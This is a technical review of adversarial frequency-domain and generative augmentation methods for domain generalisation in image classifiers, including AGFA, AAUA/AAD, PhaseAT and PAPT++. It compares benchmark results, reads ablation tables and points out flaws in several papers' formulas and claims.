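Comparing results from different papers is particularly risky on TerraIncognita. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* reran two of the older methods in AGFA's table. CORAL, which aligns feature statistics across source domains, scored 41.6% in the rerun, compared with 47.7% in AGFA's table. CDANN, a domain-adversarial method, scored 48.9%, compared with 45.8%. Both differences are larger than AGFA's lead over SWAD.

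The table also leaves out two strong competitors. Cha and colleagues had already combined CORAL with SWAD and averaged 67.3%, which cuts AGFA's lead from 1.1 points to 0.7. *Domain Generalization by Mutual-Information Regularization with Pre-trained Models* (2022) proposed MIRO, which keeps a network's features close to those it had before fine-tuning. With SWAD and the same type of network, MIRO averaged 68.1%, marginally above AGFA. AGFA did better on PACS, by 0.9 points, and slightly better on DomainNet, but MIRO did better on the other three datasets. So in 2023 it was possible to reach about 68% without an adversary.

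### The adversary and weight averaging

Kim and colleagues also trained AGFA on PACS without SWAD, which allows a rough comparison of the two ingredients.

| Training | Without SWAD | With SWAD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (published figures) | 84.2% | 88.1% |
| AGFA | 84.97% | 89.30% |

Weight averaging (SWAD) added 3.9 points to ordinary training (ERM) and 4.3 to AGFA. The adversary added 0.8 points without averaging and 1.2 with it. The 0.8-point gain depends on the choice of ERM baseline, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who built DomainBed, reported 85.5% for ERM on PACS, half a point above AGFA without SWAD.

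Without SWAD, AGFA beat the published ERM on average but not on every type of image. It was 4.5 points better on cartoons and 2.7 points better on sketches, but 1.5 points worse on art and 2.6 points worse on photographs. With SWAD, it matched or beat the published SWAD scores on all four. Training against a generator that keeps changing may make the weights swing from suiting one kind of image to suiting another, which SWAD's weight averaging would smooth out. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues report that SWAD made training more stable.

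Their tests of the weight $\eta$ also provide a control that the published rows can't. Setting $\eta=0$ removes the generator's effect on the model and leaves everything else in place. The model then scored 88.10% on PACS and 70.62% on OfficeHome, almost exactly the published SWAD figures. The gains of 1.2 and 0.9 points on these two datasets therefore don't come from a difference between laboratories or from using a distribution over the last layer's weights. The other three datasets have no such control.

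### Labels, phase and restraint

The table combines the ablation on PACS with two of the settings tested for sensitivity. Every version except the last uses SWAD.

| Version | Art | Cartoons | Photographs | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AGFA | 89.80% | 85.16% | 97.59% | 84.67% | 89.30% |
| No discrepancy loss ($\eta=0$) | 89.08% | 83.55% | 97.23% | 82.55% | 88.10% |
| Generated amplitudes given no weight ($\kappa=0$) | 89.29% | 83.55% | 97.11% | 82.17% | 88.03% |
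| Unsupervised discrepancy | 88.94% | 83.83% | 97.27% | 81.77% | 87.95% |
| Pixels generated, no labels | 88.85% | 83.62% | 97.23% | 82.10% | 87.95% |
| No amplitude mixing | 88.90% | 81.80% | 97.43% | 80.86% | 87.25% |
| No SWAD | 84.20% | 81.56% | 94.83% | 79.28% | 84.97% |

The discrepancy loss helps only when the synthetic images' amplitudes are changed. When $\kappa=0$, the images keep their original amplitudes, and training the classifiers to agree on them gives 88.03%, no better than leaving the loss out.

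It also needs labels, since both versions without them did no better than having no adversary at all.

Removing the mixing step lowered accuracy to 87.25%, with the loss concentrated on cartoons and sketches, where the full method helps most. Using the adversary without mixing is therefore worse than using no adversary. The generated spectra probably destroy so much of the image that its label no longer means much. The SMCD formula would lead us to expect this, since it rewards the generator for images that every classifier gets wrong.

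The adversary contributes 1.2 points in total, but removing the labels lowers the score by 1.35 points and removing the mixing lowers it by 2.05. These drops therefore can't be separate parts of the adversary's contribution, which depends on both the labels and the mixing.

### How sensitive is the gain?

Kim and colleagues chose their settings on held-out images from the source domains, as the DomainBed protocol requires. On both PACS and OfficeHome, the chosen values of $\eta$ and $\kappa$ also gave the highest target accuracy among those tested, which validation on source data can't guarantee. On PACS, changing $\eta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 or 0.2 lowered accuracy to 88.86% or 88.80%, respectively, and reduced the adversary's gain from 1.2 points to about 0.7.

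The AGFA paper states that accuracy stays significantly above SWAD at every strength tested, but its full results contradict this at the top of the range. Accuracy was 88.05% on PACS with $\eta=1$ and 70.62% on OfficeHome with $\eta=0.25$, no better than without the adversary. If the errors on the four PACS domains are independent, the average for full AGFA is uncertain by about 0.3 points. A gain of 1.2 points is then unlikely to be due to chance, although chance could well account for the exact height of the peak at $\eta=0.1$.

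The best mixing strength depends on the dataset. Accuracy rose steadily with $\kappa$ up to 1.0 on PACS, but on OfficeHome it peaked at 0.2 and fell almost back to the baseline at 1.0. One possible reason is that OfficeHome has 65 classes of everyday object, and telling them apart may depend more on texture and colour than telling apart PACS classes such as horse and guitar. Xu and colleagues had used the same values, 1.0 for PACS and 0.2 for OfficeHome, when mixing real amplitudes.

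### Do the amplitudes have to be adversarial?

Kim and colleagues attribute their lead over FACT to adversarial generation, but AGFA also differs from FACT by training with the discrepancy loss. On PACS, amplitude mixing with SWAD scored 88.1%, and the discrepancy loss without generated amplitudes scored 88.0%. Nobody reports using the discrepancy loss with randomly mixed amplitudes, which would be a useful control. Another would be a generator left at its random starting weights. Any fairly even spectrum gives images that look like edge maps, so an untrained generator might provide part of the benefit.

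The best evidence on this point comes from a related problem. In *DAT*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) train networks to withstand adversarial examples, in which no pixel changes by more than 8/255 of its range. Their generator closely resembles AGFA's, but it also receives the classifier's prediction for the image. They compared generated amplitudes with those of randomly chosen training images on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, using two standard attacks.

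| Amplitudes used in training | Unaltered images | PGD-20 attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 82.9% | 52.8% | 49.5% |
| Mixed with a random image's | 83.4% | 55.3% | 49.8% |
| Generated, not mixed | 81.5% | 55.6% | 50.1% |
| Generated and mixed | 84.2% | 57.6% | 51.4% |

Random amplitudes gave about half of the improvement against the first attack and very little against AutoAttack, the harder test, so the search did help here. As with AGFA, it worked best with mixing, and without mixing it reduced accuracy on unaltered images to below the baseline. Resisting tiny perturbations is a different goal from recognising sketches, so the result applies to domain generalisation only by analogy.

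### Smaller networks, single sources and coloured digits

With a smaller network, ResNet-18, AGFA averaged 84.9% on PACS, compared with 79.5% for ERM and 83.9% for EFDMix, which transfers feature statistics between images. FACT, which mixes amplitudes at random, had scored 84.5% with the same type of network, only 0.4 points below AGFA, though on a slightly different split of the data and without SWAD.

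The gains look much larger when the model is trained on only one PACS domain. The table gives the average accuracy on the other three, again with ResNet-18.

| Source domain | ERM | EFDMix | AGFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 58.6% | 63.2% | 74.2% |
| Cartoons | 66.4% | 73.9% | 77.5% |
| Photographs | 34.0% | 42.5% | 48.5% |
| Sketches | 27.5% | 38.1% | 58.3% |
| Average | 46.6% | 54.4% | 64.6% |

Adversarial generation plausibly helps more here, because a single source domain contains little variety. However, Kim and colleagues took the ERM and EFDMix figures from an earlier publication that didn't use SWAD, and they report no single-source result for SWAD alone. Some of the 18-point lead over ERM may therefore come from SWAD's weight averaging.

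Other approaches have since done better. AdvST averaged 67.1% in the Lyapunov study, with its largest advantage when photographs were the source. Its lead may come from its ability to rotate images, which amplitude changes can't do. *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* lists 68.8% for ITTA, a 2023 method that also adapts the model to the test images as they arrive.

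AGFA also failed on Coloured MNIST, which tests whether a model relies on colour. Colour predicts the label well in two domains, and the third reverses the relationship. When trained on the first two and tested on the third, AGFA was right 10.5% of the time and ERM 10.0%, while random guessing between the two classes would be right 50% of the time. Both models had learned to classify by colour. Researchers choose a model's settings by its accuracy on held-out source images, which favours models that use colour. On rotated digits, where ERM already scores about 98%, AGFA made no difference.

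### Later results

Improvements to ordinary training have since produced a higher average than AGFA's. *ERM++* (2023) improves the standard training procedure, and combining it with MIRO gave an average of 69.4% with a ResNet-50, compared with AGFA's 68.0%. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) uses contrastive learning to make the features of same-class images from different domains more similar. It scored 47.5% on DomainNet, 80.0% on VLCS and 53.7% on TerraIncognita, between 0.4 and 1.3 points above AGFA. Its DomainNet comparison apparently left out AGFA, since the best earlier method listed had 47.0% and AGFA had 47.1%. SWAD, by contrast, is still a standard reference in comparisons as recent as 2026.

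Researchers have also questioned the choice to vary amplitude and fix phase. The adversary in *PhaseAT* (2026) instead perturbs the phase of an image's brightness channel and leaves the amplitude unchanged, so that the network can't depend on fine texture keeping its usual arrangement. On tissue slides and retinal photographs, this raised accuracy over ERM by up to 22 points with one source domain and up to 9 with several.

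## What do adversarial frequency changes reveal about the cues a model uses?

An adversary has to find out what a classifier depends on to make an image harder to classify. If weakening one band of frequencies raises the loss sharply, the classifier was using that band. Researchers have used such changes to look for cues that predict the label only in the source data. Loss gradients can help locate the frequencies a model responds to, but they can't show whether using them is a mistake.

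### Frequency shortcuts

A *frequency shortcut* is a small set of frequencies that a network can use to recognise a class while ignoring the rest of the image. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) studied these shortcuts in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, using ImageNet-10, which contains ten ImageNet classes. Its zebra photographs have unusually strong middle and high frequencies, and networks learned to recognise zebras early in training. In a second experiment with artificial images, one of four classes used only a single frequency band. A ResNet-18 learned that class first, whether the band was the lowest or the highest. So networks start with whatever separates the classes most easily, rather than always favouring low frequencies.

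To find shortcuts in a trained network, Wang and colleagues removed one frequency at a time from the images of a class and ranked the frequencies by how much the loss rose. They then deleted all but the top 5% of these frequencies from every test image. If the network still recognises images of that class, but also assigns many filtered images of other classes to it, the network is probably using a shortcut.

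| Class | Training | Recognised in full images | Recognised in filtered images | Other filtered images given this label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | Ordinary | 96% | 80% | 12% |
| Container ship | Ordinary | 94% | 54% | 19% |
| Wagon | Ordinary | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Zebra | Restyled images | 96% | 6% | 0.2% |
| Siamese cat | Restyled images | 96% | 98% | 55% |

The restyled images had their textures replaced to make the network rely on shape. This removed the zebra shortcut but created another, which led the network to label more than half of the other filtered images as Siamese cats.

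A shortcut can help or harm, depending on the target domain. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) extended the search for shortcuts to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Networks did better on classes with shortcuts than on other classes when tested on new photographs or on photographs with noise, blur or weather effects. They did worse on those classes when tested on paintings, toys and cartoons, which may omit cues such as stripes that remain visible in fog.

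The 2025 study also tested frequencies in groups instead of one at a time, and found shortcuts that the earlier method had missed. On ImageNet-10, a ResNet-18 recognised 90% of oxen and 88% of airliners with the new filter, compared with 2% and 8% with the old one.

### Using gradients to find overused frequencies

Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2022), in *When Neural Networks Fail to Generalize?*, mapped a network's sensitivity by adding one wave at a time to the source images and recording the error rate. When all the waves had the same strength, the total sensitivity of networks trained on MNIST was unrelated to their accuracy on other digit datasets. When each wave had the average strength of its frequency in the source images, the less sensitive networks were clearly more accurate. A sensitivity map therefore depends on the strength of the waves used, and equal changes at every frequency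 are a poor model of how domains differ. Their method, SADA, perturbs amplitudes most at the frequencies where the map made with average strengths shows the greatest sensitivity.

He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization*, set out to stop networks from learning shortcuts at all. They start from an equation for how convolutional networks learn:

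$$\frac{d|k_j|^2}{dt}=c\,|k_j|^2\,|\phi_j|\,(s-a)$$

Here $k_j$ is a filter's response at frequency $j$, $\phi_j$ is the strength of that frequency in a pattern that distinguishes the classes, $s-a$ is how much of the pattern the network has still to learn, and $c$ is a constant. Growth is proportional to current size, so small advantages compound. If one frequency is twice as strong in the pattern as another and both responses start equal, the stronger one's $|k_j|^2$ grows a hundredfold in the time the weaker one's grows tenfold. He and colleagues infer that altering the spectrum of the training images can change what the network learns. The equation comes from work on linear networks, so it motivates this inference for the networks they train but does not prove it.

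The method makes two kinds of altered image, both of which keep the original phase. *Adversarial Amplitude Uncertainty Augmentation* (AAUA) calculates the mean and variance of the amplitudes in a square of low frequencies. It then shifts both in the direction that raises the loss, with step sizes set by how much each varies across the training batch. If the mean is 100 and varies by 20 between images, five steps up take it to 200. This is a much larger change than adding noise to individual frequencies.

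A network that can no longer rely on low frequencies may turn to shortcuts at high ones. *Adversarial Amplitude Dropout* (AAD) is meant to prevent this. It calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to each amplitude, rescales the gradients to run from 0 to 1, and uses the result as the probability of setting that amplitude to zero. A frequency with a rescaled gradient of 0.8 is therefore missing from about 80% of the altered images. (The printed formula subtracts the maximum where it should subtract the minimum, and taken literally would drop nothing. It also omits the absolute value that the text implies. Raising a helpful amplitude lowers the loss, so its gradient is negative, and without the absolute value the most helpful frequencies would be the last to go.)

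The table shows average accuracy with a single source domain. For PACS, each of the four domains serves as the source in turn.

| Method | Digits | PACS | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 49.3% | 46.1% | 54.1% |
| SADA | 76.6% | 65.7% | 77.3% |
| FFM, another frequency method | 73.5% | 70.4% | 77.8% |
| AAUA and AAD | 81.4% | 67.9% | 78.3% |

With photographs as the only source on PACS, He and colleagues also list AdvST at 64.1%, compared with 58.4% for their own method. Over all four sources, AdvST's average in the Lyapunov study was less than a percentage point below theirs. AAUA accounts for most of the benefit on PACS, since accuracy fell to 63.9% without it and to 66.5% without AAD. The method also helped match photographs of the same person from different cameras. When the training and test photographs came from different collections, mean average precision rose from 27.9% to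 33.8% in one direction and from 25.0% to 34.2% in the other.

### Did the networks use fewer shortcuts?

Most papers on augmentation report only accuracy, but He and colleagues also measured shortcut use, by averaging the results of the 2023 filtering test over the ten classes. A lower average suggests that the model uses fewer shortcuts.

| Training | Class recognised in filtered images | Other filtered images given its label |
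|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.6% | 4.1% |
| AugMix, which blends random alterations | 24.2% | 4.6% |
| Restyled images | 25.0% | 9.0% |
| FACT, which mixes amplitudes at random | 27.4% | 4.8% |
| AAUA only | 26.5% | 6.8% |
| AAD only | 28.0% | 8.3% |
| AAUA and AAD | 21.2% | 3.0% |

Only the combination clearly lowered both rates. Each half alone made false labels more common, which fits the idea that a network deprived of one shortcut learns another. He and colleagues make the stronger claim that the earlier augmentation methods increase shortcut use. Their results only partly support this, because those methods raised the second rate but lowered the first. For restyled images, the Siamese cat alone accounts for about 60% of the second rate.

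The test has two weaknesses. It ranks frequencies one at a time, which is the procedure that missed the shortcuts for oxen and airliners, so a network could have switched to a shortcut the test can't detect. A network might also score lower because it performs poorly on any image missing 95% of its frequencies. He and colleagues acknowledge that the measure's reliability still needs to be studied.

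### Attacking the phase instead

*PhaseAT* attacks only the phase of an image's brightness (luminance) channel and leaves the two colour channels alone. If $X$ is the Fourier transform of the brightness channel, the altered version is

$$X'=|X|\,e^{i(\angle X+\delta)},\qquad |\delta(u,v)|\le\epsilon$$

Every wave keeps its strength, but its crests move, and $\epsilon$ limits how far. The adversary chooses $\delta$ to maximise the classification loss.

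In the four-pixel signal (5, 1, 1, 1), shifting the phase of frequency 1 by half a radian, and that of its partner frequency by the opposite amount, gives roughly (4.8, 0.0, 1.2, 2.0). The peak remains, but its two neighbours (treating the row as a loop) were equal and are now about 0 and 2. Changing only the amplitudes could not make them unequal.

A small phase change $\delta$ adds about $iX\delta$ to the transform. If $G_X$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to $X$, the gradient with respect to phase is therefore

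$$G_\delta=-2\,\mathrm{Im}(G_X\odot X)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two frequency by frequency and Im takes the imaginary part. The adversary then repeats the update

$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\big(\delta+\eta\,W\odot\mathrm{sign}(G_\delta)\big)$$

in which $\Pi$ clips the result to the permitted range. The *saliency mask* $W$ is the size of the gradient rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With the standard five steps of $\eta=0.2$, a frequency with a mask value of 1 can move by up to one radian, about a sixth of a wavelength, if $\epsilon$ allows it. At a mask value of 0.1, it can move by only a tenth of that. Since $X$ is a factor in the gradient, the mask tends to favour strong waves, which in natural images are mostly the low frequencies.

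The network trains on both versions of each image, with the loss $\lambda\,\ell(x)+(1-\lambda)\,\ell(x')$ and $\lambda=0.5$, so the original and the altered image count equally.

### Results on tissue slides

The main experiments use Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from five hospitals, labelled C0 to C4. A DenseNet-121 is trained from random weights to detect tumours in the slides. The table compares PhaseAT with ordinary training and with RAS⁴DG, which varies amplitudes at random. Each number is the average accuracy on hospitals not used in training.

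| Training data | ERM | RAS⁴DG | PhaseAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 only | 58.75% | 72.10% | 74.31% |
| C2 only | 52.08% | 72.08% | 74.31% |
| C3 only | 48.15% | 57.72% | 59.98% |
| C4 only | 55.64% | 56.43% | 58.64% |
| Four hospitals, one held out | 77.9% | 81.6% | 85.7% |

The 22-point gain for C2 starts from a very low base, since guessing between two classes would be right half the time. Random amplitudes achieved 20 of those 22 points. PhaseAT's lead over RAS⁴DG is also strangely constant, between 2.21 and 2.26 points in all four single-source rows, although its lead on individual hospitals ranged from at least −1.4 to +4.9. With four training hospitals, where the baseline is stronger, PhaseAT beat ERM by 7.8 points and RAS⁴DG by 4.1.

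Pretraining removes most of this advantage. A DenseNet-121 that began with ImageNet weights averaged 90.7% with ordinary training, five points above PhaseAT from scratch, and adding PhaseAT raised the average only to 91.7%. Accuracy rose from 82.6% to 88.8% on C2 but fell from 92.6% to 86.9% on C4. The average gains were larger for a ResNet-18 (4.2 points, from 78.5% to 82.7%) and a vision transformer (5.0 points, from 69.3% to 74.3%).

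The ablations, again with four training hospitals, show how much accuracy depends on limiting the perturbation. Without the saliency mask, accuracy fell to 56.5%, and on C4 it was 35%, worse than guessing. The mask both directs the attack and weakens it at most frequencies, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Perturbing the colour channels as well as the brightness gave 81.5%. Random phase changes within the same limit gave 81.9%, so about half of the gain over ERM can be achieved without an adversary.

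### Why do attacks on amplitude and phase both help?

Methods such as AGFA and AAUA keep the phase because they assume it carries the label. PhaseAT trains a network not to depend on the exact phase, and this also improves accuracy. The two assumptions can be compatible, because a horse can remain recognisable after either a large change in amplitude or a small change in phase. Phase may also carry information about the domain, as Saito and Hotta's comparison of street scenes with ImageNet suggested.

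Both attacks may also disrupt the same cue. A texture such as zebra stripes depends on the strength and alignment of particular waves, so disturbing either breaks it. Experiments with adversarial examples support this. Li and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 photographs, then combined the phase of each attacked image with the amplitude of the original, and vice versa. An ordinary network did worse on the images with attacked phase. When they trained networks to resist attacks, mixing in random amplitudes improved accuracy on images with attacked phase but hardly changed it on images with attacked amplitude. *Adversarial amplitude swap towards robust image classifiers* (2022) likewise reports that images with only the attacked amplitude are weak attacks, yet training on them gave about as much robustness as standard adversarial training. Changing one part of the spectrum in training evidently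 alters how a network uses the other.

A simpler explanation is that a network trained from scratch benefits from almost any moderate disturbance. On Camelyon17, random phases (81.9%) and random amplitudes (81.6%) did about equally well, and PhaseAT's average benefit nearly vanished when the network was pretrained. This explanation could account for half of the gain with four hospitals, but not for the 3.8 points that adversarial search added over random phase changes.

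PhaseAT's comparison seems to favour phase, since a model trained against an adversary that changed only amplitudes scored 77.9%, no better than ERM. But random amplitude changes did help on the same data, so the strength of that attack may be the problem. AGFA's generated amplitudes also hurt performance on PACS until Kim and colleagues mixed them with the original ones.

The kind of image probably matters too. The PhaseAT experiments cover only tissue slides and retinal photographs. Tissue has no fixed outline as a horse does, so small displacements of its cells and fibres are unlikely to change the label. The same attack could do more damage to sketches and cartoons, which consist almost entirely of outlines.

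### A sensitive cue is not necessarily a spurious one

A gradient measures how much the loss would change if a cue changed slightly. A cue is *spurious* if its link with the label fails in other domains, and the source data alone can't show whether it does. Suppose a classifier's score for "horse" is three times the strength of the outline plus the brownness of the coat. The gradient is three times as large for the outline, so an adversary that attacks the most sensitive cue first would attack the outline, which is the cue that survives in a sketch. AAD and PhaseAT can both attack cues that aren't spurious in this way, but they may still help if the network responds by learning more cues.

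Even a confirmed shortcut may do little harm if the network also has other cues. Of the networks in the 2025 ImageNet study, a compact transformer called CCT had the most shortcuts. It was about as accurate as a ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs (80.6% versus 80.1%) but much more accurate on corrupted ones (57.7% versus 48.9%). However, a ResNet-18 recognised 94% of window screens from their dominant frequencies but only 66% from the full images.

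Gradients can also highlight a cue that a network doesn't use. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to estimate age from X-rays of hands. In some training sets, every image of the youngest group carried a hospital tag. To check whether a network relied on the tag, they added it to other images. Networks that counted as reliant switched to the youngest group more than 85% of the time, and normal networks less than 10%. They then compared each network's gradient map for tagged images with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match. The score was 0.65 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.56 for those that didn't. In a similar test with dog breeds, the scores were 0.71 for reliant networks and 0.76 for the others, so the gradients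 highlighted the tag slightly more when the network didn't rely on it. Gradients were also unreliable when the planted cue was a blurred background, which is closer to a change of frequency than a tag is. These maps cover pixels, not frequencies, but AAD's map comes from the same kind of gradient.

Removing the cue and retraining is a stronger test. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, deleted the lowest frequencies from both training and test images. For slides of colorectal tissue, accuracy on images from the same source rose from 84% to 88%, so the network had been relying on those frequencies instead of better information. Networks trained on galaxies and satellite images also relied heavily on low frequencies, but deleting them lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1 point and raised accuracy on corrupted images by up to 3 to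 7 points. The low frequencies in those datasets were useful but fragile, so whether to remove them depends on which images the network will be used on.

Deciding whether a cue is spurious requires evidence from outside the training data. Adebayo and colleagues note that this judgement takes expertise in the subject, such as a radiologist's when the cue is a hospital tag. In the street-scene experiments, Volpi and colleagues suspected that models trained on night scenes were biased towards dark images. The suspected bias showed up because they also tested those models on daytime scenes.

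## Can image generators find hard domains that fixed transformations miss?

An image generator can put a horse in a new field or show it from a new angle, which no filter or colour shift can do. Training on generated images greatly raises accuracy on some benchmarks, but most of that gain comes from the variety of images the generator can already make. Searching for the images that are hardest for the classifier adds only about one or two points of accuracy.

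### Searching a learned model of snow

Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, replace the list of transformations with a *model of natural variation*, $G(x,\delta)$. This function takes an image $x$ and a few settings $\delta$, and returns the same scene under different conditions. Training then solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell(\theta;(G(x,\delta),y))\Big]$$

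where $\Delta$ is the set of permitted settings. If $G$ rotates the image by an angle $\delta$, the adversary looks for the worst angle. If $G(x,\delta)=x+\delta$ and $\delta$ must be tiny, the formula describes the usual defence against adversarial examples.

There is no formula for adding snow to a photograph, so $G$ has to learn it from two sets of unlabelled images, such as road signs in clear weather and in snow. The two sets need not show the same signs. A network called MUNIT learns to separate an image's content from conditions such as weather, and can then add anything from a dusting to a blizzard to a clear scene. The learned models have eight settings, so the adversary searches over eight numbers instead of every pixel value.

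One version of the method searches by gradient ascent on $\delta$. Another draws settings at random several times and keeps those with the highest loss. As printed, the second version compares draws by the total loss of a batch, which makes it a weak adversary. If an image's loss varies between draws with a standard deviation of 1, the worst of ten draws for that image is about 1.5 above average. The mean loss of a batch of 64 varies only an eighth as much, so the worst of ten draws for the batch is about 0.2 above average.

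Robey and colleagues report gains of up to 30 points on parts of ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial snow, frost and other corruptions. But their adversary can search only the kinds of variation that the developer thought to collect pictures of. This brings the method closer to domain adaptation, since a developer who has photographs of snow already knows something about the target.

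### From noise to a labelled picture

Text-to-image diffusion models remove the need to collect such pictures, because their makers have already trained them on huge numbers of captioned images. Training adds random noise to an image and teaches a network to predict the noise. Stable Diffusion, the model used below, first compresses the image into a smaller array $z_0$, and the noisy version is

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

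$\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ rises. For example, if $z_0=1$, $\epsilon=0.5$ and $\bar\alpha_t=0.64$, the noisy value is $0.8+0.3=1.1$. A network that predicts the noise correctly can recover $(1.1-0.3)/0.8=1$, while one that predicts noise of 0.8 recovers only about 0.78.

To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often in 50 steps. The text prompt influences every step, so the same noise leads to different pictures for "a photo of a horse" and "a photo of a guitar".

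The adversaries in earlier sections altered a source image and kept its label. With a diffusion model, the label is the class named in the prompt, and everything else in the image can change. The label is therefore correct only if the model generates an image of that class.

### PAPT: learning styles that have no name

*Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* proposes PAPT, which leaves the image generator unchanged and learns new "words" for its prompts. Each word is a list of numbers used in place of an ordinary word's numerical code. PAPT first learns a word for each class from the source images. It then learns words for styles, using the template "a photo of a * in the style of †", where * stands for the class and † for the style.

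PAPT starts with a memory bank of a few hand-chosen styles, such as watercolour and oil painting. It trains each new style word to produce pictures that are unlike the styles in the bank but still recognisable as their class, then adds the new style to the bank. This training is adversarial only in pushing new styles away from old ones. It doesn't use the current classifier, so it is designed to produce varied styles rather than ones that are hard to classify.

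The printed loss doesn't quite do this. It minimises $\sum_i\log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability that a picture belongs to style $i$ in the bank, and the probabilities add up to one. With three styles, the sum is about −3.3 for a picture equally close to all of them and about −9.2 for one that is 98% watercolour and 1% each of the other two. Minimising the sum therefore favours an obvious watercolour over a picture that fits no style in particular.

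The ablation on PACS shows what each part contributes. Each column gives the average accuracy on the other three domains, with a ResNet-18.

| Training images | From photographs | From art | From cartoons | From sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 34.0% | 58.6% | 66.4% | 27.5% | 46.6% |
| Plus "a photo of a [class]" | 40.2% | 59.2% | 68.8% | 66.9% | 58.8% |
| Plus class words and named styles | 55.6% | 68.9% | 71.6% | 69.4% | 66.3% |
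| Plus one learned style | 58.7% | 69.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% | 70.2% |
| Full PAPT | 62.1% | 69.8% | 78.6% | 80.3% | 72.7% |

Learned styles add 6.4 points on average, so they provide something that the named styles lack. But the largest single gain comes from ordinary generated photographs, which raise accuracy by 39 points when sketches are the source. Photographs are one of the three target domains in that case.

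### One round of PAPT++

*PAPT++* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) includes the classifier in the search. It first prepares *reference images* to keep the classes steady. To make them, it adds a small set of weights to the generator and trains only those, leaving the original weights unchanged. The training rewards images that score well on a model of human preferences and penalises images of the same class for looking alike. The adjusted generator then produces 32 reference images per class.

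After some ordinary training on the source, the method repeats this round eight times:

1. Hold the classifier fixed and generate pictures from each class prompt. Measure the classifier's loss on them, $L_{\text{risk}}$.
2. Add noise to the reference images and measure how badly the generator predicts it. This is the denoising loss, $L_{\text{den}}$.
3. Change the generator's added weights to minimise $L_{\text{den}}-\lambda L_{\text{risk}}$, with $\lambda=0.002$. Do this for ten gradient steps.
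4. Hold the generator fixed and make 16 new pictures per class, or 112 for the seven classes of PACS.
5. Train the classifier for 20 epochs on the source and generated images together.

Calculating gradients through all 50 denoising steps would be expensive. PAPT++ therefore starts with the last step only and includes one more after every 16 updates. (The equations train the classifier on the current round's pictures alone, but the description of the experiments says that pictures from earlier rounds stay in the training set.)

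### What the ambiguity set contains

For each class, the ambiguity set contains the distributions of pictures that the generator can produce while keeping its denoising loss on the references below some limit. Xu, Cheng and colleagues prove that this loss limits how far the generated distribution $P_\phi$ can be from the reference distribution $P_A$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_A\,\|\,P_\phi)\ \le\ \gamma\,L_{\text{den}}+C$$

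The proof follows the generator one step at a time. Each step draws from a Gaussian distribution, and the divergence between two Gaussians of equal variance is proportional to the squared distance between their means. That distance is in turn proportional to the error in the predicted noise. Adding up the steps gives a weighted sum of squared errors, which is at most $\gamma$ times the denoising loss. The divergence between the final pictures cannot exceed the divergence between the whole sequences of steps. (The proof also blurs the references slightly, because the divergence from a finite set of points to a smooth distribution would be infinite.)

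This only weakly guarantees that generated images match their labels. The divergence is large if the generator rarely makes images like the references, but small if it makes those images and some bad ones. If 90% of its "horses" follow the reference distribution and 10% are guitars, the divergence is at most $-\ln 0.9\approx0.11$. If half are guitars, it is still at most 0.69. The constant $C$ doesn't depend on the generator, so reducing the denoising loss can't remove it. In practice, the algorithm also penalises the loss without setting a limit on it.

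ADA's ambiguity set is centred on the source data, whereas PAPT++ centres its set on references made from class names, without any source images. The centre is therefore the same whether the source is photographs or sketches, and the source data influence the pictures only through the classifier's loss.

A second theorem bounds the loss on the target, $R_T$:

$$R_T\ \le\ \sum_k \pi_k\Big[\sup_{P\in\mathcal{B}_k}R_k(P)+L_{\max}\,\rho_k\Big]$$

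Here $\pi_k$ is the share of class $k$ in the target, $\mathcal{B}_k$ is the ambiguity set for that class, $R_k(P)$ is the classifier's average loss on pictures of the class drawn from $P$, and $L_{\max}$ is an assumed upper limit on the loss. The *coverage gap* $\rho_k$ is the total variation distance from the target's distribution of class $k$ pictures to the nearest distribution in $\mathcal{B}_k$. It ranges from 0, when $\mathcal{B}_k$ contains the target's distribution, to 1, when the target's distribution doesn't overlap with any distribution in $\mathcal{B}_k$.

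If $L_{\max}=5$, a gap of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the bound, which could still be useful. A gap of 1 adds 5, which makes the bound uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 5. The theorem therefore supports the method only if the generator already covers the target well, and checking this requires target data. Training must also find the worst distribution in the set, and ten gradient steps may not get close to it.

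### Do generated domains beat fixed transformations?

PAPT++ has the highest average in each of its single-source comparisons. The table shows the average over all choices of source domain, except for CIFAR-10-C, where models are trained on unaltered photographs and tested on corrupted ones.

| Benchmark | ERM | Best method other than PAPT | PAPT | PAPT++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 49.3% | 71.9% (ProMEA) | 72.7% | 73.4% |
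| VLCS | 59.6% | 67.5% (ProMEA) | 73.4% | 74.2% |
| OfficeHome | 54.5% | 60.3% (ProMEA) | 62.0% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 68.9% | 75.3% (UDIM) | 74.1% | 82.3% |

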